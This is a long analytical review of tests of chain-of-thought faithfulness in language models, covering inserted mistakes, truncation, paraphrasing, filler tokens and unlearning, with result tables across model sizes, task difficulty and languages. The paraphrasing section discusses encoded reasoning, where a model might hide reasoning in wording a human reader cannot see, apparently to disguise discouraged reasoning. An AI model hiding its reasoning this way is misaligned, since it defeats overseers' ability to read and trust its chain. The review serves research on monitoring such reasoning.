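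Comparing kinds of error provides a partial control, because failures unrelated to the edit should be about equally common after each kind. On MMLU, contradicting a premise led to a wrong answer in 8.5 per cent of cases, while asserting a wrong option did so in 31 per cent. Unrelated failures can hardly explain more than 8.5 points of that 31, so most of the effect must come from the content of the inserted sentence.

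On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding rates were 32.4 and 43.8 per cent. The weakest edit therefore had a much larger effect than on MMLU, but the strongest edit's rate was only 11 points higher than the weakest edit's, compared with 22 on MMLU. These results don't show whether models follow mistakes more or less on harder tasks. A higher rate of unrelated failures and misread answers would produce this pattern, but contradicting a premise may also be more misleading on those tasks.

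The result for numerical errors in hard arithmetic is much stronger. These errors led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.6 per cent for text errors on the same task, so most of the wrong answers after numerical errors must be due to the changed numbers.

Jia and Mu also compared errors of different sizes on hard arithmetic. The propagation rate was 68 per cent when they added one to a number, 66 per cent when they doubled it, and 65 per cent when they doubled it and added three. They say these similar rates rule out the possibility that any sufficiently disruptive edit would cause failure, but we would also expect similar rates if any disturbance were enough. They also checked whether words from the inserted mistake reappeared in the continuation. On BIG-Bench Hard, these words were about twice as common after propagation as after silent repair, but the rates were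 only 1.7 and 0.8 per cent.

Propagation also rose with the number of steps left, from 20 per cent with one or two to 41 per cent with nine or more. An early mistake may affect more of the later reasoning, but a longer continuation also gives the model more chances to make a separate mistake. Counting only the answers that follow from the inserted mistake, as Xin did with the boxes, would remove much of this uncertainty.

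### Larger models resist arithmetic slips

Aravindan and Kejriwal did include a control. They had 13 models complete the same partial solutions with and without an edit, using 100 GSM8K problems for each of five kinds of edit. Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy the most, by 18 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct after a clean partial solution | Correct after an arithmetic error |
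|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not published | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not published | 98% | 99% |

Even small models have high clean accuracy, so failures unrelated to the inserted mistake explain little of the damage here. Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a line to the ratio of the two accuracies and found that the ratio rose by 0.19 for every tenfold increase in parameters. They had to guess the sizes of the closed models, most at between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters. Among the models of known size, those with more than 100 billion parameters did much better than those with up to 8 billion, but there was no further improvement above 100 billion.

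The other edits had smaller effects. Changing a unit lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, adding a false claim attributed to the problem's author by 3, removing steps by 2, and adding irrelevant material by less than 1. The unit result needs caution because some questions don't say which unit the answer should be in. Removing steps amounts to a small truncation test, on which Ministral 3B lost 15 points and most of the larger models lost none.

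These results can be reconciled with Xin's, in which larger models followed a replaced arrangement of boxes more often. A model reaches the answer that a mistake implies only if it doesn't repair the mistake and gets every later step right. On short GSM8K problems, nearly all the models can do the later steps, so they differ mainly in how often they repair the mistake. Xin's models hardly ever repaired the edit, so they differed mainly in how well they did the later steps.

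Larger models can repair the arithmetic slips because an error like "40 − 7 = 89" is obvious and the question still contains all the figures needed to solve the problem again, as Gemini 3 Flash did. But an inserted wrong arrangement looks just like a correct one, and recovering the correct one from the question means redoing every earlier swap.

A model could find the mistake by redoing only one swap, because the arrangement just before the edit is still in the text. But Xin's prompt contained three worked examples in a strict format, with one line for each swap and then the answer. A model that follows this format well will go straight on to the next swap instead of checking the last one. Larger models might repair more of these edits if they were prompted to check, but neither experiment tested this.

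### Repair in models trained to reason

Models trained to reason write their long chain in a separate thinking section before the answer. One such model, the distilled Qwen in Jia and Mu's experiment, propagated far fewer mistakes than Gemma or Llama on most sets, although its accuracy was usually lower. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work that comes from reinforcement learning.

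A simpler possibility is that the model took the correct answer from its thinking section, if that section was still in the prompt. The researchers altered the steps that the model wrote after this section, when it had already worked on the problem at length. Their filter also kept only responses with at least four such steps, which they say left out many of the easier MMLU questions. The model's propagation rates are therefore weak evidence of how it treats a mistake in its main reasoning.

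Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put the mistake inside the thinking section. GPT-5 wrote an arithmetic error for each question, and the tested model continued thinking from there before answering. In one example, the error was 3 + 4 = 6. The thinking section ended with a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

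This was the usual outcome for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, they left the error uncorrected in the thinking section but still answered correctly in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B recovered within the thinking section more often, in 43 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 82 per cent on MATH500, which has harder problems. Including silent recoveries, it answered correctly in 63 per cent of cases on GSM8K and 93 per cent on MATH500. The mistakes may not have been equally damaging on the two sets, but the result shows that mistakes don't always propagate more often on harder problems.

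Phan and colleagues considered two other explanations for the silent recoveries, that the models might have memorised the answers or might have ignored the thinking section and solved the problem again. Silent recovery persisted on new, unpublished questions, when the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning, and when they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hiding the question is the most convincing of these checks, although a thinking section often repeats the figures from the question.

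The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. In unedited responses, a correct answer followed an incorrect thinking section in at most 1.9 per cent of cases. Phan and colleagues suggest that inserted errors trigger an ability to criticise that natural errors don't. But difficulty may explain much of the difference. A model's own mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for it, while the inserted mistakes were spread over all the questions. The 32-billion-parameter model normally solved about 95 per cent of the GSM8K questions.

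They also found that the models' activations after an inserted error differed consistently from those after correct reasoning, even when both answers were right. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. This is some evidence that a model can detect a mistake without mentioning it. Jia and Mu had little success when they tried to change Gemma's response to a mistake in a similar way.

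### When the chain still states the answer

In all these experiments, the model wrote the rest of the solution itself. Other researchers alter one part of a finished chain and leave the rest unchanged. If the chain ends with a line such as "The answer is 24", the model can copy the answer from that line.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third. Accuracy was 97 per cent with the original solutions and hardly changed when the first or middle third was corrupted, but fell to 21 per cent when the last third was. Most of this drop depended on the closing answer line. When Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 per cent.

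A second experiment combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. The figures show how often the model gave the correct answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Corrupted | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | Corrupted | 99% | 5% |

When the answer line was correct, accuracy was almost the same whether the reasoning was right or wrong. Garcia rightly concludes that the answer line dominates, but when that line was wrong, correct reasoning still raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the wrong answer in 59 per cent of cases when it came at the end, but in only 2 per cent when it came before the question.

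Qwen 2.5 3B still needed its reasoning steps to find an answer. When Garcia interrupted the model as it wrote its own solutions, fewer than 4 per cent of the answers it eventually got right were already available after the first step. But when a finished text stated an answer, the model mostly copied it. A test on finished chains can therefore show little reliance on steps that the same model needed when it wrote them.

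Larger models were less easily misled. On the same version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 repeated the wrong closing answer in 59 per cent of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. Garcia also reports a rate of 100 per cent at 7 billion, but that comes from a version with a more forceful wrong ending and includes answers that match the wrong number except for a minus sign. Without those answers, the rate is 30 per cent. The decline isn't equally steep in every family, as Qwen3 14B still repeated the wrong answer in 48 per cent of cases.

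The 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly 94 per cent of the time despite the wrong ending, but only 30 per cent of the time when given just the question, so it must have taken most of its answers from the written steps. A test that altered only the last line would have scored the model as ignoring the chain, even though it was relying on the rest of it. The same could be true of the larger models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment that resisted a wrong number in the last sentence.

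Garcia recommends three controls for tests of this kind:

- Measure accuracy with only the question, and check that the chain improves it clearly.
- Record where the chain states its answer. If this is always the same place, repeat the test without the statement.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the chain separately, and report all three results.

The second control is hard to implement. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence reduced this problem, but accuracy before any corruption was still only 27 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the original solutions.

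Garcia presents part of this work as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' procedure, but Lanham and colleagues discarded everything after the inserted mistake, so a closing answer line could have survived only if the mistake was in the last step. Discarding the rest of the chain doesn't always remove a stated answer, because the mistake may itself contain one. Some of Jia and Mu's text errors announced that a particular answer was correct. When they added such statements to GSM8K chains, Llama wrote nothing more in 97.7 per cent of cases, apparently because it treated the inserted sentence as the end of the solution. Jia and Mu counted these cases as propagation but left them out of their main comparison because the model did no further reasoning.

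## What can paraphrasing show at different levels of difficulty?

The paraphrase test is meant to detect encoded reasoning, a code in the wording of the chain that a human reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could produce such a code in two ways. It might reward correct answers while discouraging length, so the model packs more information into fewer words. Or it might discourage certain kinds of reasoning, so the model disguises them.

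They found little sign of a code. Accuracy after the reworded chain closely matched accuracy after the original on almost all tasks, and for almost every amount of rewording. However, they were looking for a code that explains why reasoning improves accuracy, and on most tasks reasoning improved it only slightly or not at all. The evidence therefore comes largely from AQuA, where the chain raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The chain raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six other tasks, and lowered it on HellaSwag.

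Lanham and colleagues reworded only the start of each chain, so that the model couldn't copy a stated answer. But the model then wrote the remaining steps in its own words and may have restored whatever the rewording removed. They expected that a code hidden in the wording would still be detectable. Rewording half the chain would destroy the message so far and force the model to start again, so agreement with the original answer should stay flat or fall as they reworded more. On most tasks, agreement rose smoothly. The curves for six-step chains on AQuA and LogiQA were a little flatter, but they didn't think this mattered much, because accuracy hadn't suffered.

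### Why the test is weak at both ends

On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model answered 96 per cent of questions correctly without any chain of thought, so rewording the chain, or even replacing it with nonsense, could hardly change its answers. Passing a paraphrase test on such a task therefore shows very little about whether the model relies on the chain's wording.

On a hard task, a model may give two different answers when it continues twice from the same unedited text. If its answer changes after rewording, the rewording may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, researchers need to know how often the answer stays the same when they change nothing and only sample the rest of the chain again. An invented example shows how much this matters:

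| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after rewording | 97% | 66% |
| Same answer after resampling from the unedited text | 98% | 70% |
| Difference | 1 point | 4 points |

Rewording might explain only 1 percentage point of the changed answers on the easy task and 4 points on the hard one. In total, 3 per cent of answers changed on the easy task and 34 per cent on the hard one, but the second row shows that most of those changes would have happened without rewording.

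Even the 4-point difference could be due to chance. With 250 questions and one comparison of each kind per question, its standard error is about 4 points. Halving that error would take 1,000 questions.

Subtracting the resampling rate also doesn't remove the ceiling effect. Suppose deleting the whole chain lowers agreement to 94 per cent on the easy task and 40 per cent on the hard one. Rewording then lowers agreement by a quarter as much as deletion does on the easy task (1 point compared with 4), but only about an eighth as much on the hard one (4 points compared with 30). The hard task therefore looks more sensitive to wording when the effect is measured in points, but less sensitive when it is measured as a share of the drop from deletion.

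Lanham and colleagues plotted a baseline that compares two separately sampled chains, which differ from the first sentence onward. A reworded chain keeps the content of the original opening, so we should expect agreement above this baseline even if the rewording does some harm. A better comparison keeps the original opening word for word and resamples only what follows.

### Accuracy or unchanged answers?

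Scoring by accuracy largely avoids this problem. If a model continues from its own unedited openings, sampling in the usual way, its average accuracy should be the same as with its complete chains. Some right answers become wrong and about as many wrong ones become right, so accuracy needs no correction for chance. However, a real effect of the wording could also change answers in both directions and leave accuracy the same.

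On easy tasks, a model passes the paraphrase test whether the score is accuracy or the share of unchanged answers. On very hard tasks, the two scores can give different results. If a model is guessing, rewording its reasoning can't lower its accuracy, so it passes on accuracy, but it may fail badly on the share of unchanged answers.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* mainly reports accuracy, but later work often counts unchanged answers. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the test to score individual questions instead of whole datasets. Chance then matters more, because a single changed answer to a hard question could easily be due to random sampling.

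### Rewording can remove more than a code

Accuracy can fall after paraphrasing for reasons other than the loss of a hidden message. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open reasoning models and had each model continue eight times from every edited chain. Of seven kinds of edit, including false statements and random characters, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. The researchers compared 100 of the paraphrased chains with the originals by hand and report that the content was preserved.

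The reworded text expressed less doubt. About 15 per cent of sentences in the unedited chains questioned the reasoning so far, with phrases such as "let me check", compared with 7 per cent in the reworded text and 8 per cent in what the models wrote next. Von Recum and colleagues think that the models continued in the more confident style and so corrected fewer of their own mistakes. When they added the word "Wait" after the reworded text on logic problems, the share of problems that the models mostly solved rose by 3 percentage points if the rewording covered the first tenth of the chain, but by only 0.2 if it covered nine tenths. The loss of doubt may therefore be only part of the explanation. Comparing paraphrasing with the other edits isn't quite fair, because paraphrasing changed all the text up to a given point, while the others changed or added only one step.

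A reader can see "let me check" and understand what it does, yet in the paraphrase test its effect would count as a sign of encoded reasoning.

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes a test that avoids interrupting the model. The researchers took 10,000 correct chains on mathematics problems from an early version of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had another model reword the chains, then trained Claude 3.7's base model to reason in the reworded style. Its accuracy on the MATH problems was very close to that of the same base model trained on the original chains. Models trained to write an empty chain did poorly, so reasoning clearly helped on these problems, and rewording could have lowered accuracy if some of that help had come from a code hidden in the original wording.

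Anthropic warns that paraphrasing might leave a code in the text intact, and that rewording a model's text while it is still reasoning can distract it. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks lowered accuracy by 7 per cent, even without any rewording. The published examples also show that it is hard to preserve content when paraphrasing. In one, the model correctly calculates a trigonometric value and writes "Let me double-check this computation," but the paraphrase adds "This is wrong" before that remark.

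### The same questions in eight languages

There is very little evidence on how paraphrase scores change with difficulty. Lanham and colleagues' eight question sets differ in much more than difficulty, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and Anthropic reports results on a single set. The closest thing to a direct test is an October 2026 study in which Resck and colleagues varied the language of a question but not its content.

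They used 1,347 professionally translated multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. The models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Half the subjects mainly require knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and half mainly require reasoning (formal logic, abstract algebra, and high-school and college mathematics).

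Under the Reliance Hypothesis, a model relies more on its chain of thought when it can't recall the answer, so the language should matter mainly on knowledge questions.

They tested this with four edits: keeping only the first third of the chain, replacing every character with a dot, replacing one word with its antonym, and rewording the first three quarters. For each edit, they measured how far the log probability of the original answer fell. The table shows how that fall changes with each tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language. A negative number means the log probability falls further in languages with less text.

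| Edit | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Dots | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Inserted mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

All the differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and all but the paraphrasing difference are statistically significant. The evidence from individual questions is clearer. Among knowledge questions that a model answered in both English and Yoruba, the inserted mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

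The results are less consistent across models. On knowledge questions, reliance fell as the amount of text rose for Gemma, Llama and Aya, with average correlations between −0.36 and −0.51. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.04 on one of Resck and colleagues' measures and −0.18 and −0.19 on the other two. Qwen showed the weakest trend but had the most complete data, with usable responses to 69 per cent of the Yoruba questions, compared with 13 per cent for Llama and 4 per cent for Aya.

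For paraphrasing, the result depends on the measure. When Resck and colleagues counted changed answers, the slopes were −0.012 on knowledge questions and −0.015 on reasoning questions, which correspond to change rates about 9 and 12 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. The rate rises on both kinds of question, slightly more on reasoning, which isn't what the hypothesis predicts. The drop in plain probability gives nearly the same result. Only log probability, which gives more weight to answers that become extremely unlikely, shows a clear difference between the two kinds of question.

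### Which result counts as faithful?

Resck and colleagues reverse the original scoring of the paraphrase test, so models appear more faithful in Yoruba than in English. Under Lanham and colleagues' original scoring, the same results would mean that the models are less faithful in Yoruba.

One reason they give for the reversal is that their paraphrases altered the chains a great deal and changed 16 per cent of answers, twice as many as the inserted mistakes did. But they measured the alteration by comparing characters, and a perfect paraphrase would also change many characters. The procedure also partly explains the higher change rate. After the rewording, the model wrote the last quarter of the chain again and could reach a new conclusion, whereas inserting a mistake left the rest of the finished chain in place.

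Resck and colleagues' other reason for changing the scoring is that, under the original scoring, paraphrasing and mistake insertion would disagree about which languages have more faithful chains. But the two tests don't have to agree, because they detect different failures. A model could follow its chain closely and still be sensitive to the wording. Resck and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that all four edits measure how much the answer depends on the specific text of the chain.

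We also don't know whether the paraphrases kept their meaning equally well in every language. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote them all, and it is probably much worse at Yoruba than at English. The typical Yoruba paraphrase changed fewer characters than the typical English one, but the most heavily altered tenth of Yoruba paraphrases changed far more than the most heavily altered tenth in English.

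### Could lower accuracy produce the trend?

Accuracy on the usable responses fell from 67 per cent in English to 31 per cent in Yoruba, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Resck and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the models' answers don't vary from sample to sample. But they report no control for the possibility that any small alteration to the text may change an uncertain answer.

They repeated the analysis with correct answers only. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions then disappeared for paraphrasing, even on log probability. The trend towards more changed answers in low-resource languages got stronger, with slopes about twice as steep (−0.026 and −0.029).

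Keeping only correct answers doesn't rule out guessing, because some guesses are correct. If the models either knew an answer or guessed evenly among four options, about 16 per cent of their correct answers in English and 74 per cent in Yoruba would be lucky guesses. Keeping only correct answers would then remove many unstable answers in English but leave mostly unstable ones in Yoruba, and the trend would get steeper, as it did.

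Resck and colleagues also adjusted for the model's confidence in its original answer. The trend in changed answers after rewording then disappeared on reasoning questions and slightly reversed on knowledge questions. We would expect this if rewording mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. It is also compatible with the Reliance Hypothesis, in which a model that knows less is less confident and so depends more on its chain.

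One finding seems to count against guessing as the explanation, although Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the model had written its chain. When they inserted mistakes on knowledge questions, models relied much more on the chain in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97), but within a language, less confident answers were no more affected than others (−0.01). If uncertain answers were simply easier to change, the relation should hold within languages too. But a model that guesses C halfway through the chain and then gives reasons for C may be almost certain of C by the end, and the median confidence rounded to 1.00. Confidence measured before the chain would better indicate whether the model could already answer the question.

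The evidence from inserted mistakes is more robust than that from paraphrasing. When the analysis included only correct answers, the slope on knowledge questions halved and was no longer significant, but the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions remained significant. That difference lost significance when Resck and colleagues left out Aya and Llama, the two models with the fewest usable responses in Yoruba.

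## How well do the tests work when the right verdict is known?

Researchers can't settle the dispute over how to score the paraphrase test without knowing which chains are more faithful, and the other tests have the same problem. A score can be stable across tasks and models and still measure the wrong thing. To validate a test, researchers need pairs of explanations where they already know which is more faithful. Xin's box problems come close because every state is known, but they show whether a model followed an edit, not which of two explanations describes the model better.

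### Same answer, different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) build such pairs by changing a model's knowledge. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" should be the faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" the unfaithful one. They give both explanations to the same copy and check which one a test scores as more faithful.

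They call a test's success rate its diagnosticity. If the faithful explanation gets the higher score in *W* of *n* pairs, and the two scores tie in *T* pairs, then

*D* = (*W* + *T*/2) / *n*

Random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that the unfaithful explanation gets the higher score more often.

They tested truncation, mistake insertion and paraphrasing, along with a fourth test from Lanham and colleagues that replaces the whole chain with filler tokens (dots). Each score is based on how far the probability of the model's answer falls after the edit. For paraphrasing, they subtract this fall from 1, so a smaller fall gives a higher faithfulness score.

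Suppose the first copy gives "No" a probability of 0.97 after the researcher explanation, 0.88 after the lawyer explanation, and 0.95 when dots replace either one (invented figures). The filler scores are 0.02 for the researcher explanation and −0.07 for the lawyer explanation. The researcher explanation is the faithful one and has the higher score, so this pair counts as a success.

### How often the tests get it right

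The benchmark has four tasks. Fact-checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna. The analogy task asks, for example, which country goes with Paris as Greece goes with Athens. A model can answer by using the fact that Paris and Athens are capitals, or merely that they are cities. In object counting, the edits change which objects belong to a category but not how many do. The multi-hop questions, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, require several facts. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second is for Gemma 2 9B.

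| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |

The filler-token test did best overall and was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Truncation did well on fact-checking but not on multi-hop questions. The mistake-insertion test averaged 0.54 over the eight results and the paraphrase test averaged 0.48, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

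The analogy results are doubtful, and Zaman and Srivastava advise against relying on them. They checked their edits by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on analogies it was less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

### Is it harder to tell explanations apart on easy questions?

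Truncation and filler tokens both had higher diagnosticity on fact-checking, the simplest of the four tasks, than on multi-hop questions. Averaged over the two models, truncation's diagnosticity was 0.80 on fact-checking and 0.45 on multi-hop questions, and that of filler tokens was 0.86 and 0.63. The other two tests did about equally badly on both tasks. We might have expected diagnosticity to be lowest on fact-checking, since truncation scores fall towards zero on easy tasks.

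These findings are compatible because diagnosticity depends only on which score is higher. If truncation lowers the answer's probability by 0.002 for one explanation and 0.001 for the other, both scores are close to zero, but their order may still be correct.

The comparison also doesn't isolate difficulty. Two multi-hop explanations can be almost identical, with Baldwin having three children in one and four in the other, so any test would struggle to separate them. The benchmark ranks its tasks by the number and kind of steps, which isn't the same as how hard they are for a given model. For example, with "Rihanna is a researcher" in the prompt, the model hardly needs to know anything about Rihanna.

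### Changed answers or changed probabilities?

The original tests recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava compared this yes-or-no scoring with the continuous version on Qwen. Switching to continuous scoring raised diagnosticity on fact-checking from 0.50 to 0.83 for filler tokens and from 0.50 to 0.76 for truncation. The gains for these two tests were smaller on other tasks, and truncation's diagnosticity fell by 0.02 on multi-hop questions. Diagnosticity for inserted mistakes rose by between 0.04 and 0.10 on every task. For paraphrasing, it fell on three of the four tasks, with the largest drop on object counting, from 0.53 to 0.43.

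Ties explain why yes-or-no scoring did so badly. In the first version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted a tie as a failure, and the yes-or-no filler score on fact-checking was 0.008, compared with 0.500 in the later version. If the underlying answers were the same in both versions, about 98 per cent of the pairs were ties for filler, 93 per cent for truncation and 84 per cent for inserted mistakes. On these questions, a test that only checks whether the answer changed usually can't distinguish between two explanations. This is the ceiling effect again, and a good reason to record probabilities.

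But "continuous" covers several different scores. The first version used the absolute size of the change, regardless of direction. In the invented example, the faithful explanation would score 0.02 and the unfaithful one 0.07, so the verdict would be wrong. The same error seems to have happened on a large scale. With absolute changes, filler tokens scored 0.28 for Gemma on fact-checking, compared with 0.89 in the published version. The first version concluded that all the tests often failed to beat chance and that paraphrasing was the most reliable, whereas the published version ranks filler tokens first.

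The published choice is better, because a rise in the answer's probability after an edit is not evidence that the original explanation supported the answer. Still, it is worrying that a minus sign can reverse the ranking. Resck and colleagues also found that results depended on the choice of measure when they replaced chains with dots. On knowledge questions, models relied significantly more on their chains in languages with less available text when the measure was log probability, but not when it was plain probability or changed answers.

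### Why filler tokens do so well

The filler score is the probability of the answer after the explanation, minus its probability after the dots. Within a pair, the probability after the dots is almost the same for both explanations, because the dots replace two texts of similar length. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a version that replaces every explanation with the same three symbols, which makes this probability exactly the same. As long as the model gives the same answer after both explanations, the probability cancels out, and the test only compares how confident the model is after each explanation.

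So the high filler scores show that a model is more confident in its answer when the explanation matches the facts in its prompt. They don't show that replacing a chain with dots distinguishes reasoning the model needed from reasoning it didn't.

On fact-checking too, truncation leaves texts that hardly differ. Keeping the first third of each Rihanna explanation leaves "Rihanna is a" in one case and "Rihanna is" in the other.

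Researchers usually compare scores across different questions, tasks or models. The probability of the answer without the chain varies a great deal across these, and difficulty and model size distort the scores mostly by changing that probability. The benchmark holds it nearly constant within each pair, so a test could have perfect diagnosticity and still give misleading comparisons between an easy task and a hard one.

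The dots may also improve the model's answers. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, adding filler before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent when it wrote no reasoning. If dots have the same effect, replacing a model's chain with them will understate how much the model relied on the chain.

### No clear trend with model size

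Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tests, but not truncation, on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The table lists the results from the smallest model to the largest and omits the analogy task.

| Test | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes | 0.53 / 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.49 / 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.52 |
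| Filler tokens | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.50 / 0.68 |

They found no uniform pattern. They write that filler tokens get worse on object counting as models get larger, but the published figures show an improvement. The description fits the first version of the paper and was probably left over from it.

Instruction tuning can matter as much as size. On fact-checking, the filler-token test scored 0.83 for the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning and 0.58 for the one with it. The two larger models were also compressed to save memory, which might have affected their scores.

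The strangest results come from paraphrasing on object counting, where at 32 billion parameters the test gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score in nearly nine pairs out of ten. Reversing the scoring turns a diagnosticity of 0.12 into 0.88, so on this task paraphrasing would work well if a changed answer counted in favour of faithfulness, as it does for Resck and colleagues. One possible reason is that a bad paraphrase, here written by a separate 3-billion-parameter model, lowers the tested model's confidence more when the original explanation had raised it. But on fact-checking at 72 billion parameters, the original scoring worked better, with a diagnosticity of 0.76, so these results don't support either direction as a general rule.

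### Do the results survive a different kind of edit?

The main experiments supplied the new knowledge only as a sentence in the prompt, and they used synthetic explanations rather than the model's own. Zaman and Srivastava changed each of these in turn, using Qwen 2.5 7B.

For three tasks, a method called MEMIT wrote the new facts into the model's weights. All four text-editing tests then scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on fact-checking and object counting. The weight edits often failed on fact-checking, which may explain the scores there. But on object counting they succeeded more often than the prompt edits had, and the filler-token test's score still fell from 0.63 to 0.50. On analogies, where the weight edits also worked better than the prompt edits, the filler-token score rose to 0.77 while the truncation score fell to 0.23.

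They conclude that the choice of editing method doesn't substantially affect the overall results, because the differences weren't statistically significant outside fact-checking. That seems too reassuring, since the drop for filler tokens alone is about six standard errors if all 1,000 counting questions were used. This drop also fits the explanation above, that the filler score mostly reflects whether an explanation agrees with the text of the prompt.

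When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the filler-token test's score fell from 0.83 to 0.49 on fact-checking, and paraphrasing became the best of the four tests, scoring 0.67 on multi-hop questions. On analogies and counting, Qwen often didn't mention the edited fact, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may be wrong. But models write their own chains in practice, and in this setting the best test from the main experiment did no better than chance on average.

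Even the synthetic labels rest on the assumption that the model used the fact it was given. A model told that Rihanna is a researcher might answer "No" for some other reason, and assigning a higher probability to the matching explanation doesn't prove that it used the fact.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

The unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues changes the model rather than the chain. It adjusts the model's weights to make the information in one step of the chain less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original. The adjusted model then answers the question without a chain. If its answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and a chain counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does.

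Researchers call this parametric faithfulness, and they call what the text-editing tests measure contextual faithfulness. Unlearning could detect a case that truncation misses, in which a fact written in the chain of thought is also stored in the model's parameters, so the model doesn't need to read it back. If the model uses the stored fact that Paris is in France to answer that people there speak French, erasing that fact might change the answer even though deleting the sentence that states it wouldn't.

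As Zaman and Srivastava explain in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. With yes-or-no scoring, a chain counts as faithful on the no-chain test only if removing it changes the answer, so no chain can count as faithful on both tests.

This also makes the two tests useful at different levels of difficulty. Nearly every question on an easy task qualifies for unlearning, but few will on a task that a model can't do without its chain, and some of those will be lucky guesses. Sun and colleagues also point out that numbers and operators appear throughout arithmetic and code, so making one less likely may disrupt unrelated calculations without erasing the step in question. Unlearning is therefore hard to use on many of the tasks where written steps matter most.

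### Do the two kinds of test agree?

Zaman and Srivastava compared the filler-token and unlearning tests on chains of thought that didn't mention a hint, even though the hint had changed the model's answer. At least half of Llama 3.2 3B's eligible chains counted as faithful under unlearning, on every task and with every kind of hint. Across the three models, often more than 20 per cent counted as faithful under filler tokens, and 60 per cent did in the highest case. Gemma 3 4B scored higher than the Llama models on filler tokens and lower on unlearning, so the choice of test can decide which model looks more faithful.

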